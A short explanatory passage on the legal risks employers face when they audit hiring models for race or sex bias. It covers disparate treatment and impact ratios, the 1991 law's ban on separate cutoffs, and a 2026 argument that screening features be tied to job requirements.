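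An audit that leaves the model unchanged raises much less of a disparate-treatment problem, because it doesn't affect any applicant's result. But it creates evidence that could help a plaintiff, such as a published impact ratio of 0.6. Bloomberg Government reports that the Justice Department's opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for this kind of bias. However, an employer that stops testing also loses a warning of possible claims.

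The legal difficulty returns when the employer acts on what it finds, because separate cutoffs by race would break the 1991 law. Former EEOC chair Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can use an audit to find and drop features that fail this test, which may narrow the gap without sorting applicants by race or sex.
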